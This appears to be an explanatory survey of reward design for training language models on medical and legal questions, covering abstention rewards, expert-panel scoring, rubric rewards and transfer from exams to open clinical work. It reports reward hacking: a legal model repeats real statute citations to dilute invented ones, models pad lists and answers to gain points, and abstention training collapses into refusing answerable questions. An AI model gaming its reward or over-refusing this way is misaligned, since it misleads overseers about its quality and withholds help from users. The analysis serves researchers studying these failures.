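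A reward for answers given as lists also has to account for order and length. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) describes giving full credit if the right diagnosis appears anywhere in the list, or dividing the credit by its position, so that third place earns one-third. Neither rule lowers the reward when a model adds another disease at the end, and the paper notes that models may exploit this with very long lists. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) bases the reward on both the position of the right diagnosis and the length of the list.

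*Med-R³* (2025) uses a simpler scale: 2 points for a fully correct answer, 1 for a partly correct one, such as a list of answers with at least one match, and 0 for a wrong one. If the most likely disease has a 60% chance of being correct, naming it alone scores 1.2 on average, while a list can score at most 1. If it has only a 30% chance but a list of three diseases has a 75% chance of including the correct one, the list averages 0.75 and the single answer 0.6. Listing several answers therefore raises the expected score only when the model is quite unsure.

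None of these formulas penalizes a missed emergency more than a missed minor illness. A builder could give dangerous diagnoses more weight, but experts would have to set the weights, and too much weight would teach the model to list every emergency for every patient.

### Paying for "I don't know"

A reward for abstaining needs a penalty for wrong answers, or at least a payment that makes abstaining better than a poor guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $\lambda$, and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering is worthwhile when $p - \lambda(1-p)$ is above zero, so the model should answer only if

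$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1, as in the TruthRL method, the threshold is 50%. A penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

Exams with negative marking usually set the penalty at $1/(n-1)$ for $n$ options. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares this and other exam scoring schemes on 31 language models. On a four-option question, the penalty is one-third and the threshold 25%, so a random guess earns nothing on average. Anyone who can cross out one option should still guess. Another scheme lets the test-taker choose a confidence level:

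| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 | Below 67% |
| Medium | +2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | +3 | −6 | Above 80% |

The paper used these schemes to test finished models, not to train them. Negative marking and confidence levels ranked the models in nearly the same order as ordinary accuracy did, and the strong GPT-5 models rarely abstained.

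Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on MedMCQA, the Indian entrance exam questions, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, while the reward for abstaining varied. The last two columns give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
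|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The first row is expected from the threshold, since even a random guess is right 25% of the time. Between the first and last rows, Qwen gave 29 points fewer wrong answers and about 13 points fewer right ones, so abstentions mostly replaced mistakes, but the loss of right answers was still large. Jha and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from moderate rewards as not severe, yet Qwen's accuracy fell from 67.5% before training to 48.0%. Some of that loss did not come from abstaining, since accuracy also fell to 60.6% in the run where the model never abstained. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

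Training the model to abstain on randomly chosen questions worked less well. Jha and colleagues first gave Granite supervised training in which a random 30% of the reference answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it abstained on 21% of questions but got only 49% of the others right, compared with 50% without the extra training. It abstained more often without getting better at recognizing the questions it would get wrong.

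*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the GPQA questions it attempted rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. Under this reward alone, a model could earn the full reward by never answering, so the method depends on something else to keep the model close to its original behavior.

### When a model stops answering

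Granite's complete refusal is an example of a wider problem. *KARL* (2026) describes models that learn to abstain on everything when the rewards are fixed at 1, 0 and −1. Once all rollouts abstain, learning stops. *TIAR* (2026) proposes adapting the reward for abstaining to each question, so that it is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. The threshold remains at 50%, but the model gains more by abstaining on hard questions and loses more by abstaining on easy ones.

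*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how refusal can spread even to questions that the model can answer. If answering everything would lose points on average, training lowers the model's general tendency to answer. The KL penalty should counteract this, but its effect weakens as the chance of answering approaches zero. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, which looks like progress on a training graph.

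Granite fits this account. When it always answered, it got about 49% of questions right, slightly below the 50% threshold at a reward of 0 and far below the 65% threshold at a reward of 0.3. Those are the two settings in which it mostly stopped answering. Qwen got about 61% right, which is above the first threshold but below the second, and it abstained on 41% of questions at a reward of 0.3.

Comparing rollouts within a group adds another distortion. Suppose the penalty for a mistake is 4.5, and seven of eight rollouts abstain while one answers. A right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels the size of the penalty. When answers are this rare, the confidence above which answering is better than abstaining falls from the intended 82% to 50%.

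In Che and colleagues' experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty took no more than ten training steps to silence questions that the model could still solve. A larger model recovered late in its single run. Their proofs cover simplified models, not ordinary language models in general, so the experiments matter more to a builder.

They recommend making the model answer every time and state its confidence, with a Brier reward like the one Damani and colleagues use. Once the model is in use, the developer hides answers below a chosen confidence. In their tests, this raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered. It also lets a hospital set a higher threshold for drug doses than for general information without retraining the model. Questions that can't be answered, like those labeled "unknown" in the MedCalc-Bench audit, still need a reference answer that marks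 them as unanswerable.

### Scoring against a panel of experts

Medical schools can use script concordance tests to score questions on which experts disagree. As *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* explains, each question presents a case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new piece of information. The student rates how the new information changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the suitability of the treatment, typically on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

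A panel of experts answers the same questions separately. The credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer:

$$\text{credit}_k = \frac{n_k}{\max_j n_j}$$

In an example from *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test*, six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. These answers earn credits of 1, 0.5 and 0.17. Minority answers earn less when the experts agree more closely. In an example from the guidelines in *Script Concordance Tests*, a panel splits 15, 2 and 1, which gives credits of 1, 0.13 and 0.06. The best scoring method is still under debate, according to the guidelines.

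McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave language models 750 such questions from ten medical datasets. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes the scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but not senior residents or attending physicians. Reasoning models chose the ends of the scale too often, and models failed to recognize when new information shouldn't change anything. Training that never rewards doubt might produce this behavior, but the study didn't test the cause. The best model, o3, is a reasoning model, so reasoning training doesn't always lead to low scores. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, tested only one reasoning model, o1-preview,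 which scored below GPT-4o.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the result may apply only to this kind of test. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) discusses a later study in which o1-preview outperformed physicians on some clinical reasoning tasks. Script concordance scores also measure agreement with a panel rather than patient outcomes, a limitation that *Pain Management in Older Adults* acknowledges for its panel of 13 geriatricians.

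The panel score would be easy to use as a training reward, but a model would learn less about doubt from it than it might seem. The most popular answer always earns the most, so the best strategy is still to give that answer every time. Under group comparison, partial credit may also fail to protect a minority view, just as RSIMed's may fail to protect synonyms. If half of the rollouts choose +1 and half choose +2, the update discourages the less popular answer as strongly as it would a wrong one, even though three of ten experts gave it.

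A builder who wants the model to learn the disagreement itself could ask it to predict what share of the panel chose each answer. If $q_k$ is the predicted share and $s_k$ the actual one, a suitable reward is

$$R = 1 - \sum_k (q_k - s_k)^2$$

For the 6-3-1 panel, predicting 60%, 30% and 10% earns 1.00, while putting 100% on the most popular answer earns 0.74. Small panels make the target imprecise. If 60% of all specialists would choose an answer, a panel of ten gives it exactly six votes only about a quarter of the time. The same method could work for an open-textured legal question, with a panel of lawyers predicting how a court would rule.

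## Scoring open answers with expert-written rubrics

The rewards for uncertain questions described so far only work when the answer fits a list, a percentage or a scale. A reply to the pregnant woman who wants to know what to take doesn't, because it has to include some questions, give some advice and avoid some mistakes. A rubric breaks the assessment of such a reply into small yes-or-no decisions and adds up the results.

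### From criteria to a number

Experts write criteria for one question and give each a number of points, positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for a mistake. A judge, usually a language model, reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. If $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

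$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j}$$

The denominator counts only the positive points, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a harmful one can score below 0. *JADE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system for evaluating professional reports, uses this formula and gives half marks for criteria that an answer partly meets.

Suppose reply A to the woman is "You have a bladder infection. Take nitrofurantoin for seven days." Reply B asks whether she has a fever or pain in her side and whether she is allergic to any drugs. It then tells her to give a urine sample before starting an antibiotic, and to go to hospital if a fever or side pain develops. An invented rubric might score them like this:

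| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about fever or pain in her side | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| Asks about drug allergies | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommends a urine sample before treatment | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Names an antibiotic that suits this stage of pregnancy | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| Explains when to seek urgent care | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| Recommends nitrofurantoin without asking about G6PD deficiency | −4 | −4 | 0 |
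| Recommends ciprofloxacin or doxycycline | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 30** | | **2 (0.07)** | **24 (0.80)** |

The short-answer version of the question would give reply A full marks and reply B nothing.

The rubric has no criterion about pain relief, so reply B would still score 0.80 if it also recommended ibuprofen, which doctors advise against from about week 20 of pregnancy.

Comparing rollouts within a group during training can cancel the effect of how many points a criterion is worth. If the rollouts differ on only one criterion, the update is the same whether that criterion is worth one point or ten. The same can happen with RSIMed's partial credit for synonyms.

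### HealthBench and its successor

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The criteria cover things such as factual accuracy, following instructions, and sending a patient to urgent care when necessary (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

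GPT-4.1 does the grading. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, it agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. That is a fair standard for a judge, but we can't tell from it how often doctors agree. The Decoder also reports that in tests from September 2024, replies that doctors wrote unaided scored lowest. This may be because busy doctors write short replies, while the rubric gives points for everything a reply could usefully mention.

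HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026, with 525 cases in which a clinician asks the model for help with professional work. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the benchmark's score as adjusted for response length. According to OpenMFM's review slides, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), three or more physicians checked each example over three phases.

*GAPS* (2025), which describes a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's criteria were chosen and weighted by hand without stating the evidence behind them. Its pipeline derives criteria from clinical guidelines, which makes each criterion easier to defend. But guidelines rarely settle how many points to give for a urine culture compared with a question about allergies.

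### Rubrics against reference answers

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics as the reward in training. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, working from a reference answer. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, each labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

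They tried two ways of computing the reward. In one, the judge marked each criterion and a program added up the points. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall, though it gives less insight into why a response scored well.

In a separate experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. This allowed them to compare physicians' rubrics with generated ones:

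| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a reference answer or rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with a model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rating with the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

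Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues claim that even their weakest rubrics significantly beat rating against a reference answer, but the lead is 0.3 points. Two of their comparisons seem to use the same rubric setup but report scores of 35.9% and 37.2%, so differences of about a point mean little. The test, HealthBench, also favors rubrics because it uses them.

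The reported gain of up to 31% is relative and compares rubrics with ratings that used no reference answer. The 20,000-question set produced a small gain over ratings that used a reference answer.

One printed example shows how a rubric can be as narrow as its reference answer. A man's blood is dangerously acidic, with a pH of 7.05, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The reference answer gives 780 mEq as the full correction and about 150 as a safer starting dose. The rubric makes "about 150 mEq" essential, so a response that recommends a different cautious dose loses those points. No criterion covers the cause of the acidosis, although treatment depends on it. In diabetic ketoacidosis, for instance, doctors usually reserve bicarbonate for a pH below about 7.0.

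The same rubric has a pitfall that reads "Does not mention the risks" of overcorrection. The scoring program is designed for pitfalls that describe good behavior, so it adds points when a response meets one. Taken literally, this criterion would reward leaving the risks out. Deleting all pitfall criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score, and mistakes like this could be part of the reason. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are poor at predicting which serious errors another model will make.

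### Consensus rubrics in ConRub-Med

If a criterion is wrong, the judge applies it to every rollout. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this risk by keeping only criteria that three models all produce. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each generate 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removes faulty ones, groups those that mean the same thing, and keeps a group only if all three models contributed to it. Each question ends up with at most ten such criteria, plus two general ones for factual correctness and appropriateness, all with equal weight.

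The judge marks each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), and the reward is the average, with a penalty for excessive length. Suppose one answer gets two of three points right and makes a false claim about the third, while another gets one right and omits the rest. Yes-or-no marking gives them 0.67 and 0.33, so the answer with the false claim scores higher. Three-way marking gives both 0.33. This removes the advantage of guessing, but a correct claim can still offset a false one.

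When all eight responses in a group get the same rubric score, the group produces no update. In that case, Zhu and colleagues divide the responses at random into four pairs and ask a judge which response in each pair is better. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it picks the same response both times, the winner gets an advantage of +1 and the loser −1. Otherwise, both get 0.

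They trained Qwen3-4B on 5,166 questions. The exam column below averages five medical tests with fixed answers, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions about the form of its response:

| Training | HealthBench Hard | Five medical exams | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 53.9 | 87.3 |
| Rubrics from one model (three runs) | 23.6 to 26.0 | 52.2 to 54.0 | 80.6 to 82.8 |
| Consensus rubrics, yes-or-no marking | 32.7 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
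| Consensus rubrics, three-way marking | 36.4 | 54.5 | 44.4 |
| The same, with pairwise tie-breaking | 39.0 | 54.3 | 74.7 |

The rubrics greatly improved performance on HealthBench's hardest conversations. ConRub-Med's final score was slightly above the 37.3 of InfiMed-ORBIT, an earlier method that used 28,000 training samples. ConRub-Med also ranked first on six of nine benchmarks, but against only four other open models. On the medical exams, the full method gained less than half a point over the untrained model. The method therefore seems to have taught the model more about writing fuller, better-organized replies than about medicine.

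Tie-breaking seems unlikely to have raised IFEval by 30 points. Three passes through the data make about 15,500 groups, of which 847 tied. The judge gave a consistent preference in only 90 of those, so the tie-breaking updates came from just 0.6% of all groups. Each version was trained only once, so chance differences between runs may explain much of the change.

### Physicians' criteria and models' criteria

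Writing criteria takes physicians a lot of time. Lin and colleagues report that HealthBench's rubrics took 11 months, and the total works out to about 185 criteria per physician. To reduce the experts' work, they propose having experts write general principles once and a model turn them into a checklist for each question. For 150 business questions, the experts' part took less than 15 person-days. Medicine may require more expert time because it has many specialties.

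Evidence is mixed on whether model-written rubrics are as good as experts'. In Gunjal and colleagues' training runs, model-written rubrics did as well as physicians' when the model writing them had a reference answer, and about 3 points worse when it didn't. Rubrics also helped judge models of every size prefer a practitioner-approved answer to an altered version, and the smallest judges gained most. However, Zhu and colleagues cite results from the RubricBench benchmark showing a substantial gap between experts' rubrics and generated ones.

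Two medical experts compared ConRub-Med's consensus criteria with criteria from a single model on 17 questions, without knowing which were which. Both rated 99.3% of the consensus criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of the single model's. Nearly all criteria in both sets were medically valid.

The experts rated only the criteria on the list, so their ratings don't show what was missing. Requiring three models to agree probably makes omissions more common, because it discards any criterion that only one or two of them produce. If two of the three omit G6PD deficiency, for example, that criterion is lost. A sensible compromise is to let models draft criteria from a trusted reference answer and have physicians add what is missing, particularly criteria for dangerous mistakes.

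### From statutes to legal documents

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, a family of Chinese legal models, use rubrics only at the end of training. Reinforcement learning goes through five stages:

| Task | Reward |
|---|---|
| Recite a statute from its name or number | Word overlap with the official text |
| List the provisions that apply to a set of facts | F1 score, with a provision counted if its wording is close enough |
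| Answer a case question with 16 options | The right option |
| Predict a court's judgment | A judge model's comparison with the real decision, with figures correct to within 10% |
| Draft an indictment, defense pleading or judgment | A rubric for that type of document, from a model trained to provide them |

The checkable stages have familiar weaknesses. Leaving "not" out of a long statute barely changes the word overlap. Even with 16 options, random guessing produces at least one right answer in 40% of groups of eight answers. The 10% margin, however, is a good way to allow for judicial discretion. If the court imposed 36 months, any prediction from 33 to 39 earns the reward.

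Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on China's judicial exam questions from 56.4% to 62.4%. Li and colleagues didn't test a version without the rubric stage, so that stage's contribution is unknown.

### Diluting invented citations

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, show how giving one quality of a legal answer its own reward can go wrong. They rewarded a model for the share of its statute citations that were real. This reward was a separate rule, not part of a rubric, but a rubric criterion that counted citations the same way would have the same weakness.

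Suppose a response cites two real statutes and two invented ones, which scores 0.5. Citing one of the real statutes another 16 times raises the score to 18 out of 20, or 0.9, and both inventions are still there. The model learned to do this:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reward always on | Reward retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citations that are real (the reward) | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
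| Citations per response | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |
| Score for applying the right law | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |

By these averages, invented citations fell only from about 1.5 to 0.8 per response. If they had stayed at 1.5, the extra citations alone would have raised the share to about 0.88, so most of the improvement came from adding citations rather than inventing fewer.

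The last column shows the team's remedy. When the model's best score on a separate set of legal questions stops improving, the program switches off the extra reward and returns to the best earlier checkpoint. This limited the repetition, though the gain in applying the law is small and comes from one run. A builder could also fix the reward itself by counting each statute only once and subtracting points for every invented one.

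### Length, coverage and the judge

A rubric with mostly positive criteria encourages long answers, because each additional statement may earn points and rarely loses any. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this happened in their runs with yes-or-no marking. Those runs had higher training rewards than the three-way runs but a lower average on medical benchmarks. The higher rewards are weak evidence of this, since an answer with an error always scores lower under three-way marking. The full method, which subtracts points for errors, produced the shortest responses, and this is stronger evidence.

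A high rubric score on HealthBench doesn't guarantee a high score on HealthBench Professional. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) report that two of their models each scored 67.2 on HealthBench, which doesn't adjust for length, but scored 37.1 and 68.3 on HealthBench Professional, which does. Length may explain only part of the gap, because the models had different starting points and training data, and the benchmarks contain different tasks.

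Builders can limit the reward for length in several ways. Lin and colleagues divide a report's score by the logarithm of its length, so a report of 1,000 tokens needs a score about 11% higher than one of 500 to end up with the same result. Li and colleagues compare each reward with an average that gives longer responses more weight. If a good response with a reward of 1 has 300 tokens and a bad one with a reward of 0 has 100, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the good response's margin above the average falls from 0.5 to 0.25. This makes the update favor length less, but it can't correct a judge that gives long answers too many points.

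False claims need a separate check, because a judge may accept one that is stated confidently and matches a criterion. Lin and colleagues have a program look up factual claims on the web and give no credit to any conclusion that depends on a claim it can't confirm. This would catch an invented statute, but it requires a search for each claim, which could be too slow for training.

Rubrics also require many more verdicts than short answers do. ConRub-Med's training set has 59,378 criteria, so training with eight rollouts and three passes requires about 1.4 million verdicts. In *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) criticize rubric rewards for the resources this takes and for relying too heavily on a judge model. They train a separate reward model to score several aspects of a medical answer, but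 it learns from scores supplied by a language model, so that judge's mistakes can carry over.

Chen and colleagues cut the cost of grading by training an 8-billion-parameter grader on GPT-4.1's verdicts. Since GPT-4.1 also grades HealthBench, part of any improvement there could come from learning what GPT-4.1 accepts. HealthBench Professional is a better check on improvement because it uses a different grader, GPT-5.4.

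They also combined rubrics with exact-match rewards for exam questions. Models trained on rubrics alone did well on HealthBench but worse on exams, and models trained on exam questions alone did the reverse. The mixture did well on both and beat rubrics alone on open questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes another study in which a mixture beat either reward on its own. Another advantage of exam questions is that the model can't increase its reward by writing more.

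## Testing whether gains carry over to open clinical and legal work

A model that scores higher on exams after training may not have become better at the work the exams stand for. To settle this, a builder could train two copies of one base model on the same questions, using a different format for each copy. Experts would then mark both copies' free-text answers to new cases without knowing which copy wrote them.

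The closest studies each lack part of this. Liu, Li and colleagues trained models on questions with and without options, but these were academic questions with images, and no experts marked the answers blind. For HuatuoGPT-3, Chen and colleagues trained copies of one base model on exams and on open medical tasks, but the two sets contained different questions and a model did the marking. *MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, 2026) reports exam and open scores after every training stage, but for only one sequence of stages. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) varies the test format but not the training format.

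An exam also differs from real work in three ways that are easy to confuse. The first is format, because in real work the model must name a suitable drug for the pregnant woman with a urinary infection without seeing it in a list. The second is information, because the model must find out about a fever that her message doesn't mention. The third is the user, who may not describe her symptoms fully or follow the advice. Training could close one of these gaps and leave the others unchanged.

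### One base model, trained on exams and on open tasks

Chen and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not yet been trained to hold a conversation. One copy practiced on 10,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA and earned its reward for the right option. Another practiced on 10,000 open tasks that GPT-5 Chat had written from case reports, each with a rubric. A third copy practiced on both sets. All three also learned from GPT-5 Chat's sample answers until their own answers scored as well. The last three columns show exam scores:

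| Training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Medbullets | MMLU-Pro, medical | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 0.0 | 30.7 | 41.2 | 11.7 |
| Multiple choice only | 24.2 | 3.2 | 64.5 | 80.5 | 24.8 |
| Open tasks only | 63.7 | 36.6 | 44.8 | 67.0 | 12.5 |
| Both | 65.4 | 39.1 | 64.0 | 81.2 | 24.9 |

Multiple-choice training added 33.8 points on Medbullets, a set of medical exam questions, but only 2.1 on HealthBench, which grades responses in health conversations against physicians' rubrics. This is the clearest medical evidence that exam gains do not always carry over to open-ended tasks.

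Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the contrast. First, the copy trained on multiple choice was not trained to write to patients, and HealthBench gives points for what a reply mentions. Qwen's own conversational version of the same model scores 45.9 on HealthBench, so much of what the multiple-choice copy lacked may be general skill at replying rather than medical knowledge. Second, the copy trained on open tasks had an advantage on the test because its training rewards followed HealthBench's scoring method.

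Another result from the same project avoids the first problem. One copy of the model learned only by imitating GPT-5 Chat's answers to both sets of questions, and another learned only from the rewards. Their scores on the Medbullets exam were almost the same, at 49.7 for the imitation copy and 48.1 for the reward copy. On HealthBench, the imitation copy scored 30.4 and the reward copy scored 59.8, a difference that the exam alone would not have revealed.

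The table also contains evidence for transfer. Adding the exam questions to the open tasks raised HealthBench by 1.7 points and its hardest part by 2.5, and it restored nearly all of the exam gain. But the copy trained on both sets had twice as many questions, and the table gives only one score per setting, so chance or the extra training could explain HealthBench gains this small. Transfer in the other direction was larger on two of the three exams, with open tasks alone adding 14.1 points on Medbullets and 25.8 on the medical part of MMLU-Pro. Some of that gain may come from learning to give a readable answer, since the score on MedXpertQA, the hardest exam, rose by less than a point.

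Exam scores are somewhat predictive of performance on open work when models differ in general ability. Chen and colleagues list ten general models, from Qwen3-8B to GPT-6 Astra. Their ranking on MedXpertQA is fairly close to their ranking on HealthBench Professional (rank correlation 0.77, where 1 means identical rankings) and less close to their ranking on HealthBench (0.49). This relationship may not hold after targeted training. HuatuoGPT-3-27B beats GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional, 71.4 to 62.5, but trails it on MedXpertQA, 48.1 to 64.4.

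### Exam rewards for a model that can already converse

Vitabile and colleagues started from two small Qwen3 models that already answered patients reasonably well. Two supervised stages came first, in which the models imitated long answers by Baichuan-M3-235B, a large medical model. Two stages of reinforcement learning followed, on the exam questions that the AlphaMed team had selected. The exam columns average seven benchmarks:

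| After this stage | 1.7B, exams | 1.7B, HealthBench | 4B, exams | 4B, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.95 | 53.00 | 63.10 | 63.00 |
| First supervised stage | 57.48 | 70.33 | 67.93 | 74.00 |
| Second supervised stage | 59.70 | 70.33 | 69.29 | 74.00 |
| First reinforcement stage | 60.00 | 70.33 | 68.85 | 74.00 |
| Second reinforcement stage | 62.62 | 70.33 | 70.54 | 74.00 |

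Reinforcement learning raised the exam averages by 2.9 and 1.3 points but did not change the HealthBench score. The entire gain on open-ended work came from the first supervised stage, which used multiple-choice questions as prompts. Such questions can therefore help with open-ended work if the model learns from a good written answer and not just from the letter of the correct option.

The unchanged HealthBench scores are slightly suspicious. They appear to be averages of three whole numbers, which would hide small changes, but it would still be surprising for both models to get identical averages after four different stages. The later figures may have been carried over from an earlier checkpoint. If the scores are correct, they are mildly encouraging for exam rewards, because the reinforcement stages also penalized long responses. The finished 4B model averages 909 tokens per answer, compared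 with 2,953 for the model it started from, and its open score did not drop as a result.

So exam rewards had little effect on HealthBench in either project, whether or not the model could already converse. Gains seem to carry over better to tests that more closely resemble the training format. Zhang and colleagues' model did well on a second multiple-choice exam, and Taveekitworachai and colleagues' own run on AlphaMed's questions slightly improved short answers, though the published AlphaMed model did far worse on them. These results come from different models and comparisons, but they mostly fit a pattern in which the gain shrinks as the test becomes less like the training format.

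### Separating format from missing information

Liévin and colleagues trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated consultations scored with a rubric, so their results can't show what a model learns from checkable answers. Their format comparison is still useful because it uses CRAFT-MD, a benchmark in which the model either reads the full case or questions a simulated patient, and then either picks a diagnosis from a list or writes its own.

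| Information | Answer | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full case | Options | 94.2% | 93.7% | −0.5 |
| Full case | Free text | 81.3% | 84.5% | +3.2 |
| Consultation | Options | 82.4% | 84.0% | +1.6 |
| Consultation | Free text | 58.1% | 62.8% | +4.7 |

Before training, removing the answer options lowered the model's score by 12.9 points when it had the full case. Making it gather the facts itself lowered the score by 11.8 points when it had the options. Doing both lowered the score by 36.1 points, well above the 24.7-point sum of the separate drops. A list of diagnoses probably helps most when the facts are incomplete, because the model can still choose the one that fits best. A real consultation provides neither the list nor all the facts, so an exam score overstates a model's ability most in that setting.

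Training helped most with free text and least with options. Liévin and colleagues note that none of the changes was statistically significant on its own, and the model had little room to improve from 94.2%. The gains look more similar as a share of the errors the model made before training. Training removed 17% of the errors in free text with the full case, 11% in free text after a consultation, and 9% with options after a consultation. Still, someone who tested only full cases with options would have concluded that the training achieved nothing.

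### Higher scores from fewer questions

The information gap can widen while the average score improves. Murphy and Saenz first taught a model to handle prescription refills from examples, and it asked 2.8 questions per case. They then rewarded it only for the outcome, with a small penalty for each question. The average score rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but the model asked only 1.3 questions per case, and its score on high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. This was a single run with seven high-risk cases, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable.

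The penalty per question doesn't fully explain such a change. In the emergency task, outcome rewards cut the number of questions from 2.5 to 1.8, but Murphy and Saenz calculated that the best possible strategy under the same penalty uses about 3.9. The trained models had learned a habit that needed fewer questions and worked on common cases.

Training with simulated patients doesn't guarantee good interviewing either. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with 14 trainees and 8 experts in simulated psychiatric encounters. Baichuan-M2, the strongest medical model in the comparison, had trained with simulated patients, but on five objective measures the trainees outscored it by an average of 27 points and the experts by 37.

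The subjective ratings in *MentalHospital* were more favorable to the models. The best model scored higher than the experts for diagnostic rigor (3.14 against 2.54) and treatment (3.48 against 2.96), but lower for professional interviewing (3.72 against 4.25). The lower interviewing score fits the CRAFT-MD results, in which gathering the facts was a large part of the difficulty.

### When people use the model

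Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the third gap in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios as if they were the patient at home. One scenario describes a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions they had considered and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

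Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others listed the relevant conditions. When given a whole scenario directly, the models on average named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models, and did about equally well at choosing an action.

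The transcripts show where the information went missing. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, so roughly a quarter of the cases were lost because the model didn't get or didn't use the facts. About another third were lost between the conversation and the person's final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right, and people were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. (Some of the drop may come from the scoring. Any relevant condition counts, so a model that lists several has more chances than a person who lists one or two.)

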